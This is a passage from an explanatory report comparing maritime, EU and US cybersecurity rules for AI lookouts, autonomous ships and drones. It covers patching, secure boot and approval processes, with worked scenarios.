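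A camera outside the scope still faces limits on how it connects to the ship's systems. IACS treats every out-of-scope system as an untrusted network and requires it to be physically separate from the ship's security zones, unless it meets the same requirements as the zone it joins. A lookout camera that displays its detections on the bridge screens would need a controlled connection that passes only documented traffic. These limits are probably the most useful protection E26 offers against a compromised AI device, because they do not depend on how well the device is built.

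The approval process can discourage this separation. According to ABS's *IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a configurable network switch needs E27 approval if it manages a system's communication, but an unmanaged switch does not. A supplier in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the unmanaged switch, which cannot divide a network into zones.

### The IMO's guidelines and its code for autonomous ships

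The IMO revised its *Guidelines on maritime cyber risk management* in 2025 and again on 28 May 2026. The 2026 version recommends an inventory, regular software updates, separation of operational technology from office networks, and a policy on hardware and software suppliers. It lists remote control systems for autonomous ships among the systems to protect, but does not mention AI models, secure boot or false sensor signals. All of its controls are recommendations, including those it describes as a minimum.

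An older resolution, MSC.428(98) from 2017, gives them some force. It calls on flag states to see that shipping companies deal with cyber risk in the safety management systems that international law already requires. It has applied to ships in service since 1 January 2021, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *IACS adopts new requirements on cyber safety* (2022). The company decides how to manage the risk, and an auditor checks whether it has a procedure.

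In May 2026 the IMO adopted its voluntary code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* explains that the code applies only to cargo ships, and IMO (2026) adds that these must be large and trade internationally. It covers single autonomous functions even when a crew aboard does the rest. Approval requires a risk assessment. A human master stays responsible and must be able to intervene, but may be ashore.

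That last provision is hard to reconcile with E26, which requires someone on board to accept each remote connection. A shipyard that wants an uncrewed cargo ship to meet both will need the classification society to accept an equivalent arrangement on shore.

The code's treatment of AI is hard to judge. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* presents it as a framework for "AI-enabled" ships, while DNV describes it as technology-neutral, and DNV's summary lists no test for a model or for start-up software. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* analysed an advanced draft because the final text was not public at the time.

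Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, though DNV says that date may move. At the same meeting, the IMO approved a plan for a separate Maritime Cyber Code, which will also be voluntary, and agreed that from 2028 ships may carry VDES, a newer radio system designed for secure data exchange, in place of AIS. But VDES contains an AIS component, so a ship using it can still receive AIS messages that anybody could have sent.

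### The Coast Guard rule

The US Coast Guard's rule *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, published in January 2025, applies to US-flagged vessels, port facilities and offshore installations that already need a federal security plan. They have had to report cyber incidents since 16 July 2025. Training was due by January 2026, and they must have a cybersecurity officer, an assessment and a cybersecurity plan by July 2027. The Coast Guard asked for comments on giving vessels two to five more years.

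The rule requires a list of approved hardware, firmware and software. Owners must also patch "without delay" flaws in critical systems that attackers are known to be exploiting, or document some other protection. This patching requirement is more relevant to the FortiGate flaws in the tanker investigations than to the Jetson's. CISA had recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24148 in April 2026, so the rule would not have made that fix urgent. The rule also would not have applied to the VL Prosperity, which flies the Liberian flag.

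### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on companies that make, import or sell products with software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report an actively exploited flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it, even in products they sold years ago. ONEKEY published its method for bypassing the Jetson's secure boot eight days earlier, but no attacks were known, so this duty would not have required a report even if it had been in force.

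The act's main duties start on 11 December 2027 and mostly cover products placed on the market from then on. A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws and must protect its programs and settings from unauthorized changes. Secure boot is an obvious way to do this, but the act does not require it. The maker must also supply security updates for as long as it expects customers to use the product, normally at least five years.

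This could change the market for edge devices more than any maritime rule. A company can still build a new product around a Xavier module after NVIDIA stops fixing the module's software. To sell that product in the EU after December 2027, the company would need its own source of patches.

The act excludes equipment under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, which covers items that international conventions require ships to carry, such as radar and AIS. An AI lookout that no convention requires should remain within the act, so its camera and the radar on the same bridge may fall under different laws even though the lookout combines their data. The act also excludes certified aviation products and products made exclusively for defence.

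The EU's AI Act names poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, but its security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI lookout that only gives advice would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act leaves marine equipment and certified aircraft largely to their own sectors' laws.

### Where a drone comes from and how secure it is

US drone policy consists mostly of rules on origin, which exclude a drone because of who made it or where it was made. A rule on security instead sets a test that a drone from any country can pass or fail.

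Since 2019, US law has barred the Pentagon from buying drones made in China or fitted with certain Chinese parts, such as flight controllers and cameras. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended a similar ban to other federal agencies and, from December 2025, to purchases made with federal money. That month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve new radio equipment before it can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical components. Models it had already approved may still be sold and used.

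These rules can reduce the risk that a foreign government forces a manufacturer to hand over data or send a harmful update. They do not show whether a drone checks signatures or accepts commands from unauthorized people. A DJI model with the kind of flaws that Schiller and colleagues found could remain on sale because it was approved early enough, while the FCC could refuse a better-protected new model from an allied country.

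Restricting equipment by origin can also obstruct patching, because the FCC normally controls changes to equipment on its restricted list. The agency issued a waiver so that already approved drones could receive software updates until at least 1 January 2027.

The Pentagon's Blue UAS list combines the two approaches. Assessors check where a drone's parts came from and test its security, including by trying to break into it. Green UAS, run by the trade association AUVSI, offers a similar assessment for commercial drones. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Blue list from its ban for the rest of the year, so a foreign-made drone can be exempt if it passes the Blue UAS assessment. The detailed results are not public, so a buyer should ask whether the testers tried to defeat secure boot and which software release they examined.

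| Rule | Whom it binds | Updates | Boot integrity | Sensor data and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E26 and E27 | Larger ships contracted since July 2024 | Tested and recorded; no deadline | Clean copy for recovery | Checks on data from untrusted networks |
| IMO guidelines, 2026 | Nobody directly | Recommended | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| MASS Code | Nobody; voluntary since July 2026 | No specific duty in DNV's summary | No specific duty in DNV's summary | Risk assessment |
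| Coast Guard rule | US-flagged vessels and sites with security plans, since July 2025 | Exploited flaws without delay, or other protection | List of approved firmware | Nothing specific |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers in the EU; main duties from December 2027 | Normally at least five years | Protection against unauthorized changes | General risk assessment |
| US limits on foreign drones | Federal buyers; makers seeking FCC approval | None | None | None |

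### An AI camera on a ship built in 2015

Suppose a shipping company fits an AI lookout to a Liberian-flagged cargo ship in late 2026. E26 and E27 do not bind the ship because its building contract was signed too early. The owner could still seek the optional cyber notation, based on E26, that ABS has offered for existing ships since June 2025.

The company must still cover the camera in its safety management system, and IACS's *The incorporation of cyber risk management in safety management systems* (2024) recommends how to do this. If the maker sells the camera in the EU, it has to report exploited flaws. The maker does not have to promise five years of patches, because it sold the camera before December 2027. The Coast Guard rule does not apply to a foreign ship, even one that regularly calls at Texas ports.

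No rule therefore sets a deadline for the owner to fix security flaws in this camera, or requires secure boot on it or a test of its model with an adversarial patch. The cheapest improvement is to apply E26's network separation to the camera. If the same computer later steers the ship, the flag state could apply the MASS Code but does not have to.

### A new autonomous vessel

An autonomous cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage, contracted in 2026 for international voyages, is much better covered. E26 and E27 apply, and they cover its AI navigation computer because the computer steers the ship. The supplier cannot easily get the computer exempted because IACS normally requires an exempt system to have no network connection to anything else. A surveyor will witness tests of logins, network barriers and recovery. Nobody has to test whether a flag or a false radar echo deceives the model, unless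 this comes up in the risk assessment under the voluntary MASS Code.

The survey boat in the running example has to meet almost no maritime cyber rules. It is far below 500 gross tonnage and is not a cargo ship, so E26 is guidance and the MASS Code does not cover it. It also would not normally need the federal security plan that triggers the Coast Guard rule. If its builder sells such boats in the EU after December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will probably apply. Until then, the owner's main tool is the purchase contract, which could include E27's list, a patch deadline, a readout of the secure-boot fuses and tests of the model at night and in rain.

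### A commercial drone

A private American company that inspects bridges with a foreign-made drone can keep flying it if the FCC approved the model before the ban. If the company wins a federally funded contract, it may have to replace the drone. The replacement will have an acceptable origin, but only its inclusion on a list of tested drones would show that someone had examined its security.

The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 governs most small commercial drones. It covers pilots, aircraft and flights but does not require signed updates or secure boot. In August 2025 the agency proposed cybersecurity requirements as part of new rules for flights beyond the operator's sight.

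In the EU, most small drones carry a product class mark instead of an aviation certificate, so the Cyber Resilience Act should cover them. The Act excludes large drones that have an aviation certificate, which fall under aviation law. These rules don't specifically require operators of small drones to test whether a pattern printed on an umbrella can fool the drone's tracking system.

### Is there evidence that the rules work?

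There is evidence that suppliers are getting certificates, but very little evidence that ships are harder to break into. Kongsberg, a Norwegian equipment maker, lists E27 approvals for a vessel-positioning system from at least four classification societies, some valid until December 2030. The number of approvals suggests that suppliers take E27 seriously, but also that some work is duplicated, since the societies are applying the same requirement.

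Two articles from one shipping blog describe difficulties, but neither counts them. *What Classification Societies Actually Verify* (Captain Ethan, 2025) blames most project delays on inconsistent documents and having no one to coordinate the systems. *Redefining System Suppliers' IACS UR E26/27 Interpretation Trends* (2026) reports that some suppliers refuse to hand over inventories and network diagrams that E26 requires. If so, classification societies are at least asking for information that owners could not easily get before.

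Inspection results will take longer. A large ship often takes two or three years to build, and the owner doesn't have to show records of the cyber programme until the first annual survey after delivery. For many of the first ships under E26, that survey will be in 2027 or 2028. The programme is checked at later annual surveys only if the classification society asks. The full set of witnessed tests is repeated when the class certificate is due for renewal, usually after five years.

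The Cyber Resilience Act's fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, also do not apply until December 2027. Reports of exploited flaws go to the authorities and may never become public. The Coast Guard estimated that its rule would cost about $1.2 billion over ten years, but it could not quantify the attacks prevented.

### Does certification slow patching?

The argument for binding rules is that buyers cannot see how secure a device is, so a builder who spends time on secure boot may lose a sale to a cheaper competitor who left it out. A common minimum removes that disadvantage. IACS argues that such minimums have to apply consistently across everything an attacker could reach. Its secretary general, Robert Ashdown, added that surveyors must be able to apply them consistently, according to The Motorship's *IACS updates two cyber security requirements*.

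The main objection, which Nordmark raised over Log4Shell, is that approval delays urgent fixes. Approval takes 30 of the 135 days in the survey boat's schedule. Abolishing it would be worthwhile, cutting the average number of open advisories from about 1.5 to 1.2, but integration and the wait for port would still take 105 days.

Regulators have tried to reduce the conflict. Under E26, the society approves the owner's process for changes in advance, then checks records to see whether the owner followed it, so a routine patch does not have to mean recertifying the whole ship. The Coast Guard accepts another documented protection when an owner cannot patch immediately. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible, which would shorten testing. The NVIDIA customer who asked for the individual code changes wanted a similar separation.

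*A goal-based approach to the development of maritime digital-ecosystem cybersecurity standards* (2025), a proposal to the IMO from Canada, the United Kingdom, IACS and others, favours rules that state a goal and leave the method open. Such rules stay useful longer than a list of approved products, but they give surveyors less to measure.

E26 requires records of software changes but sets no limit on how much worse an updated AI model may perform at night before the owner has to keep the old one. An owner and a surveyor could agree in advance on a fixed set of test images and a limit on missed vessels for each condition, such as night. The owner could then release any model that stayed within those limits and seek new approval for any that did not.
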